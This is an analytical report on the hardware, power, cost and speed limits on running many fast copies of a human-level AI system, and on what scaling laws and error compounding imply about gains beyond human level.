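Estimates also differ in whose hardware they count. The blog post estimates that the world's chips could run only 6.8 million workers, while Epoch AI estimates 7 million at OpenAI alone. One reason is that the post assumes too few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. The post also expects each chip to generate less than half as many tokens as Epoch AI's figures imply. With 16 million chips, all running models, the post's method would give 30 million workers. At that scale, Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 chips would become about 230 million.

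Most of these calculations underestimate how much long documents reduce the number of copies the hardware can run. A model keeps a record of the text so far in the chip's memory and rereads it for every new token. Copies on the same server can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own record. A server with 600 gigabytes of memory left after loading the parameters could hold 600 copies whose records take 1 gigabyte each, but only 60 whose records take 10. Moving this data also takes time, so the chips spend more time waiting and do less arithmetic. Epoch AI acknowledges that a better estimate would count the total speed of the memory as well as FLOP. The blog post assumes that earlier text adds almost nothing to the hardware needed because the server stores it and need not process it again, but the stored text still takes up memory and has to be reread. A human-level worker would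 have to keep track of a project for weeks, so the effect could be large.

No human-level model exists yet, so nobody can measure how much computing power one would need to run. If it had ten times as many active parameters as GPT-5, the same chips would run about a tenth as many copies. If it also had to think ten times longer to do each task reliably, they would run about a hundredth as many. More efficient methods would let the same chips run more copies, but developers may use the gains to make models more capable instead. The blog post predicts that they will do so until about 2027, which would leave the computing power needed for each AI worker roughly unchanged.

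The counts also depend on both the number of copies and how fast each one works. A copy generating 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.6 million tokens a day, so about 2.2 million copies running at once would produce OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens. Counting those copies as 7 million workers means that each does the work of about three people. Counted the same way, the millions of fast copies that Amodei expects to be possible by about 2027 would equal tens or hundreds of millions of workers.

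### Using extra chips twice

The calculations so far divide a fixed amount of hardware among copies of a given model. A developer with more chips can train a better model as well as run more copies, and Epoch AI argues that this lets output grow faster than the number of chips. Training a model once benefits every copy, whereas a company has to train each new human employee separately.

The argument needs two assumptions. For a given model, twice as much compute for running it gives twice the output, because twice as many copies can work. Also, training compute and inference compute can replace each other. A developer can train a model less and get the same result by letting it think longer or make more attempts, or train it more and save on each task. If x times less training requires xᶜ times more inference compute, then

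output is proportional to I × Tᶜ

where T is the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on running the model. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then gives 2 × 2 = 4 times the output. With c at 0.5 it would give 2.8 times, and with c at 0 only the extra copies would count and output would just double.

Carl Shulman made the same point in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, where he said that extra compute can be used to train larger AI systems as well as to run more copies of the existing one.

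Under compute-optimal training, a model with four times the training compute has twice the parameters, so each token takes twice as much compute to generate. If c is 1 in the formula, output per FLOP rises fourfold, so each token must be worth eight times as much. Such a gain may be realistic where one good answer replaces many failed attempts, but it seems unlikely for routine work that the smaller model already does well.

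Epoch AI points out that training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. The argument can still hold, because a developer that doubles both each time keeps their ratio constant and never has to trade much of one for the other. But the gains must eventually stop, because generating a token takes at least about one FLOP however good the model is, and for any task there is a point beyond which more training makes no useful difference. The formula therefore describes increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings. Its first assumption, that twice as many copies do twice as much work, is easiest to accept when the copies work on separate tasks.

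In the same article, Epoch AI models what would happen if AI systems could manufacture chips themselves and put all their output into making more. Each doubling of the number of chips would also raise the rate at which they multiply, so growth would keep accelerating. The model leaves out factories wearing out, chips becoming obsolete and everything else a chip industry needs, so it illustrates a tendency and is not a forecast. For now, the number of copies grows only as fast as people can build and pay for the hardware.

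### Chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, was in short supply, as was advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. Factories for both need specialised equipment and trained staff, which take time to assemble. Making the processors themselves was less of a difficulty, since AI chips used only a small part of the capacity of the most advanced production lines.

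The study estimated that continuing the training trend until 2030 would take almost 20 million H100s for a single run. Since one company could expect to get about a fifth of the supply, world production would have to reach roughly 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million in January, and by May Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The stock tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, it would pass 100 million around the middle of 2027.

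These totals measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) rates each chip by its peak number of simple operations per second relative to an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The total therefore rises when factories switch to better chips, even if they make no more chips than before. The measure may overstate how many copies can run when each copy has to keep long documents in memory, because chips' memory does not necessarily improve as fast as their arithmetic.

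Memory and packaging were still scarce in early 2026. *How Many Digital Employees* reports that the three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their output through 2026, and predicts that the shortage will last until at least 2028. It puts the 2026 packaging capacity of TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, at about 680,000 wafers (the discs on which chips are made). TSMC was on course for about 400,000 a year at the end of 2024, so capacity would have grown by around 40% a year, near the low end of Epoch AI's range. The post gives no source for these supply figures, so they are weaker evidence than the sales totals.

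The same post forecasts 1.4 billion digital workers by 2030, about 200 times its figure for 2026. Only a factor of ten comes from having more chips, and nearly all the rest comes from an assumed fourteenfold improvement in efficiency. Without that improvement, the chips would support about 70 million workers.

### Power

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected electricity to become the first limit on large training runs. It predicted single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States, up from 3 at the end of 2023. If the largest company got a third of the US total, it would have about 10 gigawatts.

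Companies now plan to reach that scale much sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits, three years ahead of the 2024 projection, which was deliberately cautious and covered only the United States. But OpenAI still has to build or rent most of that capacity, and power stations and grid connections can take years to complete.

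Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the AI chips sold worldwide so far would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, before counting cooling and other equipment. The number of workers a gigawatt supports is less certain. Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers implies under 80 watts each, while *How Many Digital Employees* assumes 650. A hundred million workers would therefore need between 8 and 65 gigawatts. Even the higher figure is physically possible, since the United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, but it is several times what all American data centres used in 2024.

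The blog post concludes that packaging will run short long before electricity does, but it compares packaging capacity with half of the world's electricity, which no government would give to data centres. Operators can use only the power they can connect at a particular place and time, which is much scarcer.

Supplying power for running copies is easier than supplying it for training. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a single copy needs only a few dozen. Copies with separate tasks can run at different sites, wherever there is spare electricity. The size of the largest data centre therefore matters more for training a human-level system than for running many copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had the computing power of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 site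 in Memphis to the equivalent of about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies 14 or 15 workers per chip, and at that rate the expanded Colossus 2 could run about 20 million workers.

### Money

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. While this growth lasts, large errors in estimates of how many copies could run matter less than they seem to. If a human-level system turned out to need ten times as much computing power as expected, growth would make up the difference in about 20 months.

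Some of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Whoever had a human-level system could try to rent much of the rest, and could outbid most other users because the system could turn computing time into valuable work. Renting can add compute quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. However, existing contracts tie up many chips, and a few companies control most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips are also scarce, and the hourly price of renting one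 rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

AI developers cannot expand for long by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading developers start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

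The supply depends on spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading it. Although chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, quadrupling the supply every year would require annual spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

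Copies that can do human work might earn enough to pay for that expansion. *How Many Digital Employees* puts the cost of a digital worker at about $510 a month at cloud prices, although customers pay almost $3,000 after the model developer and the software company add their margins. A developer that runs copies for its own research avoids those margins. At $510 a month, 7 million workers would cost about $43 billion a year, close to the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. A hundred million would cost about $600 billion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If a human-level system kept that cost advantage across most kinds of work, its owner could buy more chips with the copies' earnings. If it cost more per hour than the people it replaced, the number of copies would stay small no matter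 how many chips factories could make.

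## How fast a single copy can run

A developer with more chips can run more copies, but most of the extra chips would not make any single copy faster. A copy generates one token at a time, so extra chips speed it up only if they can share the work on each token. That work takes a few thousandths of a second, so even small delays in passing results between chips add up. All measured speeds come from current language models, so they cover only the part of a professional's work that those models can do.

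### What happens in one step

A model produces each token in a decoding step, which runs through the model's layers in sequence. A large model has around a hundred layers. At each layer, the chips read the layer's parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. If several chips share a layer, they also have to exchange partial results before the next layer can begin.

On a single chip, reading the model's parameters from memory takes most of the time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory once, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. A model that filled the memory and used every parameter for every token could generate at most 42 tokens a second. If each parameter took up one byte, the arithmetic for each token would take about 0.08 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would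 be idle more than 99% of the time, so making them faster would not speed up the model.

Newer chips have both more memory and faster memory. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 lecture, the head of the chip company MatX says Nvidia's Rubin generation has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 20 terabytes a second, so a full read takes 15 milliseconds. He says the time for a full read has stayed near 20 milliseconds for many generations. A model that stays the same size does run faster on newer chips, since a Rubin chip could read the same 80 gigabytes in 4 milliseconds.

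### Why fast tokens cost more

The idle arithmetic units give providers a reason to serve many users together, which is called batching. Once a chip has read a parameter, it can use it for hundreds of users' tokens before reading the next one. Up to a point, adding users makes each step hardly any longer, and the users split its cost. Pope estimates that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much per token.

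The chips spend as long on arithmetic as on reading parameters when the batch is about 300 tokens, one from each user. The batch must be larger for a "mixture of experts", a model that divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 19 times as many users, or roughly 5,700, to do as much arithmetic per parameter read. Batches smaller than these also save money. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

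A provider can shorten each step by putting fewer users in the batch, because the chips then do less arithmetic and reread fewer users' records of earlier text. Each user then has to cover a larger share of the cost. In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor offered fast modes that generated tokens about 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. There is a limit to the speed a user can buy, because the chips have to read the parameters at each step even for a single user.

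### Splitting a token's work among chips

Splitting each layer across many chips makes reading the model faster, because the chips read their parts at the same time. Giving whole layers to different chips makes room for a larger model, but each token must still pass through the chips one after another.

In 2022 Steinhardt estimated how short a step could become if a developer divided the layers among as many chips as could work efficiently. Leaving out constant factors,

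time per step ∝ L × R³ ÷ C

where L is the number of layers, C is the speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and R is the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data.

The cube comes from how the work is divided among chips. A layer's parameters form large grids of numbers, and each chip applies a square block of a grid to a batch of tokens. If the block is m numbers wide and m high, and the batch has m tokens, the chip does m × m × m multiplications but moves only about m × m numbers. That is about m multiplications per number moved, so m has to be at least about R or the chip will wait for data. The smallest efficient job is therefore about R³ multiplications, which take time proportional to R³/C, and the L layers have to run one after another. The model's width doesn't affect the time because a wider layer can use more chips.

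A developer can run a copy even faster by accepting some idle time on the chips. Halving m cuts each job to an eighth of its size, but the chip then spends about half its time waiting for data. Each job therefore takes a quarter as long, and each token costs twice as much. Speed would quadruple every time the cost per token doubled. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt calculated from this that the hardware for k³ copies could instead run one copy k² times as fast, so the hardware for 125 copies could run one copy at 25 times the speed.

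The fast modes on sale in 2026 cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, while at Steinhardt's rate six times the cost should buy 36 times the speed. Some of the difference may be profit, but a more important reason is that the rate leaves out the fixed delay of each message between chips, which Steinhardt noted would eventually stop the gains.

### Delays between chips

According to Epoch AI, an exchange of results within one Nvidia server takes 30 microseconds under a common protocol, even if the message is a single byte. In a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, these delays would add up to 9.6 milliseconds per token. That would limit the model to about 100 tokens a second even if memory reads and arithmetic took no time.

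Faster protocols exist, but the delay also grows with the number of chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a simple formula in which the time spent reading is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while the time spent waiting for messages rises with the square root of that number. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on H100s, assuming that a message takes one microsecond to pass from one chip to the next.

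| Chips | Reading per token | Waiting for messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the copy slower. This is a firmer limit than diminishing returns, because buying more of the same chips can't overcome it. With very many chips, engineers would route the messages differently, so the speed would actually fall more gradually.

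The delays also reduce the benefit of faster memory. In Steinhardt's formula, doubling the memory bandwidth halves R and cuts the time per step to one-eighth. Erdil expects the same doubling to shorten a step by only about 20%, because top speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth. Chips from the company Groq have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but services that used them were generally only two to three times as fast as the best services on Nvidia chips, which supports Erdil's estimate.

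Erdil estimates that the top speed of Llama 3 70B rose 45% over two generations of Nvidia chips, from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. (These speeds are lower than the figure in the table because they come from a more detailed model that includes other delays.) By comparison, OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in a single year. If both trends continued, the number of copies would grow much faster than the speed of each.

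Speed may improve more quickly because chip makers are connecting more chips with fast links. The H100's generation connects 8 chips in each fast group, and the next generation, Blackwell, connects 72 (Solmaz 2026, *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*). Links between racks are about eight times slower, and each hop to another rack adds on the order of milliseconds to the time needed to generate a token.

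Mixture-of-experts models have a further delay because, when many tokens in a batch need the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds that expert. *FLINT* (2026) identifies this imbalance as the main cause of time lost to synchronisation when a model is spread over many chips.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step. It can do this because the predicted tokens are all available at once, like the text of a document it processes. The large model accepts the predictions up to the first rejected one and replaces that one, and the small model starts again from there. The acceptance rule ensures that the finished text has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own, so quality does not suffer.

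Suppose the small model guesses five tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, which is typical of the pairs Erdil tested. By his formula, a round produces an average of

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens.

If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the five guesses add half a step, so the round lasts 1.5 steps and the copy runs about 2.2 times as fast. In Erdil's fuller calculation, Llama 3 70B runs 66% faster and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 runs twice as fast, at the same cost per token.

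Guessing further ahead soon stops helping. At 80% acceptance, even unlimited guesses would yield only five tokens a round on average, because the first wrong guess ends the round. A better small model would raise that limit but would probably be slower.

### How fast the hardware could go

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) calculated how fast a single copy could run with perfect software and no stalls in reading memory. Real systems using the same chips would be slower. With 128 chips and 2025 memory technology, each of the three models they studied could give a single user more than 600 tokens a second. Llama 3 405B, the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token, would reach 776.

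Erdil estimates that a model of this size can generate at most 122 tokens a second, even with speculative decoding. The two estimates differ mainly in how long the chips wait for one another. Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange among all 128 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, while an exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds in Erdil's detailed model.

At 776 tokens a second, a step lasts 1.3 milliseconds. Reading from memory takes about 0.7 milliseconds and nearly all the rest is waiting, so even infinitely fast memory would leave this model below about 1,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that extra memory bandwidth is largely wasted unless exchanges between chips take around one microsecond. Reaching that speed is more an engineering problem than a physics one. They mention that Anton, a specialised supercomputer, has passed messages between neighbouring chips in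 0.05 microseconds.

With faster memory, or with chips as large as a whole silicon wafer, the study projects 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even when the copy works with 128,000 tokens of earlier text. Some of this hardware has already arrived, since Rubin's bandwidth of 20 terabytes a second slightly exceeds that of one of the study's future designs. Reaching 10,000 tokens a second, however, would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to generate more tokens in parallel.

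A review in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) objects that the study's baseline chip has only half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. This may be because the study models a single piece of silicon, while the B200 joins two. But doubling the bandwidth would raise the speed from 776 tokens a second to only about 1,100, because it would not shorten the waiting.

Sankaralingam, a co-author of the study, gave higher figures in the slides for a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*. He claims that established technologies can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens a second for one user. On 128 chips, GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in his table that does so, and it uses only about 5 billion of its 116 billion parameters for each token. Kimi-K2, which uses 43 billion of its trillion parameters, reaches 2,600 tokens a second, and Llama 3 405B reaches 780.

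DeepSeek-V3 runs at 661 tokens a second in the 2025 study and 2,400 in the slides, probably because the study has the chips read all of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, while the slides count only the parameters in use. Counting only those is reasonable for a single user, who needs only a few experts at a time. Therefore, 5,000 tokens a second is plausible for a model that uses few parameters per token, but it is about twice what the same hardware could do with the largest models in the table.

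Specialised hardware has already run a smaller model at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a demonstration in which Cerebras, a company that builds wafer-sized chips, ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 1,500 tokens a second.

### What top speed costs in copies

The study by Davies and colleagues also shows that, with long texts, 128 chips can run either one copy of Llama 3 405B at 743 tokens a second or about 380 copies at 42 tokens a second each. The single copy is 18 times as fast but produces less than a twentieth as much text as the 380 do together. At Steinhardt's exchange rate, it would be about 50 times as fast. On 480,000 similar chips, roughly the number Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used to run models in 2025, a developer could run either 3,750 fast copies or 1.4 million slow ones.

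Speeding up one copy means giving up more of the others when texts are short, because copies with short records share the hardware so well. The same 128 chips could then run about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens a second each, or one copy at 776 tokens a second.

Developers rarely need to go to that extreme, because copies can share the chips and still run at close to top speed. With Llama 3 70B and short texts, slowing from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second gives almost 30 times as many tokens per watt. Sankaralingam says that giving up 5% to 10% of the speed usually makes the system about five times as efficient. A developer could therefore run a few dozen fast copies for little more than the cost of one. Whether the fast copies would get more done than a larger number of slow ones depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

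### Compared with human speed

The conversion to human speed is less certain than any of the hardware figures. One method compares a model's token rate with the rate of human thought, which is 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second. Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute in April 2023, close to the human rate. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* reports that by early 2026 leading agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were generating about 100 tokens a second. That is 12 times human speed, well above the fivefold advantage Steinhardt had predicted for 2030.

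The other method compares how long a copy and a person take to finish the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts an hour of human software work at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so a copy would have to generate between 28 and 280 tokens a second to keep pace with a person. A copy running at 100 tokens a second would work at about 0.36 to 3.6 times a person's speed.

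| Tokens per second | Example | Relative to human thought | Relative to human software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Leading agents, early 2026 | 12 times | 0.4 to 3.6 times |
| 250 | The same with a 2.5-fold fast mode | 30 times | 0.9 to 9 times |
| 600 | Davies and colleagues, 128 chips with 2025 memory | 72 times | 2 to 22 times |
| 2,800 | Davies and colleagues, top of the near-future range | 340 times | 10 to 100 times |
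| 5,000 | Sankaralingam's claim | 600 times | 18 to 180 times |

The right-hand column is the better guide to how long a job takes, because it includes a model's false starts and rechecking. But it covers only software tasks and one model from 2025, and it assumes that the copy never has to wait for a program or an experiment to finish.

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 100 times human speed matches the upper end of what near-future hardware could do for software work, though it would be modest if speed were measured by thoughts. A thousand times human speed is much further off, because it would take about 8,300 tokens a second by the thought measure and between 28,000 and 280,000 by the software measure. These rates are well above what Davies and colleagues think better hardware alone can reach.

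Running a model faster is already affordable for some work. At six times Epoch AI's estimated cost, GPT-5 would do an hour's worth of debugging for $6 to $60, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

In The Star's *More more more tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), Erdil says that a single agent running continuously processes 700 million tokens a week. That is almost 1,200 a second, about 12 times the speed at which leading agents write. Such totals can include text the agent reads and the output of helpers it starts, as well as the text it writes. A copy reads much faster than it writes because it can process all the tokens of an existing document at once, so a job that is mostly reading could go faster than the table suggests.

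### Larger models and longer thinking

A human-level system may be larger than the models in these calculations. For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model ten times larger would run at about a third of the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The shortest step achieved was 4 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters and 32 milliseconds with 540 billion, so the larger model was 68 times the size and took 8 times as long. The relation is weaker for mixtures of experts. Kimi-K2, for example, runs faster than Llama 3 405B despite having more than twice as many parameters.

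The number of layers limits speed more than their width does, because every layer adds another delay. Designers can therefore make a model faster by making it wider and shallower, or by running two parts of a layer in parallel, which Erdil calculates could halve the number of exchanges per layer.

If a copy has to think for ten times as many tokens to do a task reliably, it takes ten times as long, even if it generates tokens at the same speed. At 5,000 tokens a second, it would do software work at 1.8 to 18 times human speed instead of 18 to 180. If it also used ten times as many parameters for each token, the square-root rule would reduce this to between 0.6 and 6 times human speed.

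Long projects raise the cost of running a copy fast more than they slow it down. In the study by Davies and colleagues, lengthening the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens slowed a lone copy of Llama 3 405B by only 4%. But each copy in a batch has its own record of its context, which the chips must reread. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes. With more than about seven such copies in a batch, the chips spend more time reading records than parameters. Newer designs use much smaller records. DeepSeek-V3's record is about a sixth the size of Mistral Large 2's, so more copies can share the chips before this becomes a problem.

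Gwern expects large gains from reducing the number of tokens each task takes. Developers could prune wasteful reasoning, give the model a larger vocabulary so that each token covers more text, or design programming languages that take fewer tokens to write. They could also make the model smaller or build its parameters permanently into a chip. Gwern gives no measurements of the combined savings, and a system that needed its long reasoning to reach human level would have less to prune.

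## What training curves say about going beyond human level

A developer can use extra chips to train a better model instead of running more copies or faster ones. The best-measured scaling laws describe how much this improves the model. If the improvement shrank quickly enough, a human-level system might stay near human level however much its owner spent on training, and the owner could get more from it only by running it faster or running more copies. "Human-level" here refers to performance across all cognitive work, but the measurements cover only text prediction and a few kinds of task.

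### The fitted law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below. The second term is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from learning from too little text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

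To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute could multiply both N and D by about 3.2, giving 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms would then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss to 1.86.

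That is a drop of under 4% in the total loss, but most of the total is the floor, which training cannot change. The avoidable loss, the part above the floor, falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. A hundred times the compute would halve the original avoidable loss.

Loss is easier to picture as a number of choices. At a loss of 1.94, a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from seven equally likely ones. At 1.86 the number is about 6.5, and at the floor it is 5.4.

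Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the predictions noticeably. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, which the original team later confirmed. In addition, the paper's margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

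The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It changes the worked example as follows.

| | Original constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Fall in total loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Fall in avoidable loss | 29% | 34% |

In both versions, the total loss falls by a small percentage and the avoidable part by a much larger one. The versions differ more on the floor, by about 0.12, which is as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would take off Chinchilla's loss under the original constants. So nobody can say with much confidence how close a given model is to the best possible prediction.

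### What the floor means

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face. E therefore depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and the result implies a floor of 1.87. A model that reached the floor for one collection could still improve on another.

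The formula doesn't convert loss into a level of ability, so we can't tell from the floor how capable a model that reached it would be. It could be very capable. Many scientific papers describe an experiment and then report the result. The researchers learned the result by running the experiment, but a model that predicts it from the description has to work it out. Predicting text perfectly would therefore take abilities that the people who wrote it did not have. However, a model can also lower its loss by learning which spelling mistakes are common, which does little to help it do a professional's job.

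The exponents, which determine how fast the avoidable loss falls, are not fixed either. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their exponents with a theoretical value of 0.5 and wrote that future training methods should try to raise them. If both exponents were 0.5, ten times the compute would remove 44% of the avoidable loss instead of 29%.

### Are small gains in loss small gains in ability?

The test of Chinchilla gives some direct evidence. Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The fitted formulas predict that Chinchilla's loss would be only 1% to 3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

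An average loss also hides large differences between kinds of text. Chinchilla's prediction error was about 3% lower than Gopher's on general web pages, 11% lower on computer code and 16% lower on old books. Some of this improvement may be memorization, because Chinchilla was trained on more text and so is more likely to have seen the test material. Another model, Jurassic-1, did worse than Chinchilla on most of the texts but better on mathematics problems. So even a correct forecast of the average loss is not enough to predict what a model will be good at.

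Those who expect diminishing returns point to the cost of each improvement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, if moving a system up one level took a hundredfold increase in spending, the next level would take another hundredfold increase.

Ord makes a similar point in his essay for Forethought. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord grants that the improvements were easy to notice, but adds that people in most fields would expect that from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but Ord argues that this doesn't change how steeply the compute needed rises from one step to the next.

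Neither Altman nor Ord concludes that scaling is a waste of money. Altman claims that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, though he gives no evidence. Ord says only that real-world value may grow much faster than the technical measures. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of Ord's essays, described a simple case where it would not. If a model learns to do tasks that take people twice as long, and people earn a fixed hourly wage, each task is worth only twice as much. Scaling would then lose money if it more than doubled the cost. The commenter thought this case too simple, and it probably is, because a finished project can be worth far more than the hours spent on it.

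### Small errors and long tasks

The main argument on the other side is that small improvements add up over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a task with many steps, where a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through t steps is p multiplied by itself t times. The length of task that the model completes half the time is therefore

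H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it do tasks ten times as long. If the length of task it could do doubled from 100 steps to 200 and then to 400, its accuracy would only need to rise from 99.3% to 99.65% and then 99.83%. Progress would appear to be running out on any test that scores single steps, even though task length kept doubling.

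The formula assumes that errors are independent of each other and that the model never repairs them. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy, a model's chance of a perfect record would stay at about even or better for 69 turns. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell below an even chance within 15.

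Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation history, the models became less accurate at later steps, and their accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers grew. Larger models handled long conversations better but were just as vulnerable to their own errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and stayed accurate at the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was wrong.

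The formula is too optimistic when one error makes others more likely. Ord found that it fits better on realistic work, where a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person explains how AI agents' success rates decline on longer tasks. Treating errors as independent may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some systems and badly wrong for others.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that errors are never repaired. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy checks its work and fixes nine in ten mistakes. Its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete rises from 69 steps to 693. Programmers routinely do this by running tests. Checking helps less when a mistake is hard to notice or impossible to undo. Sinha and colleagues also found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

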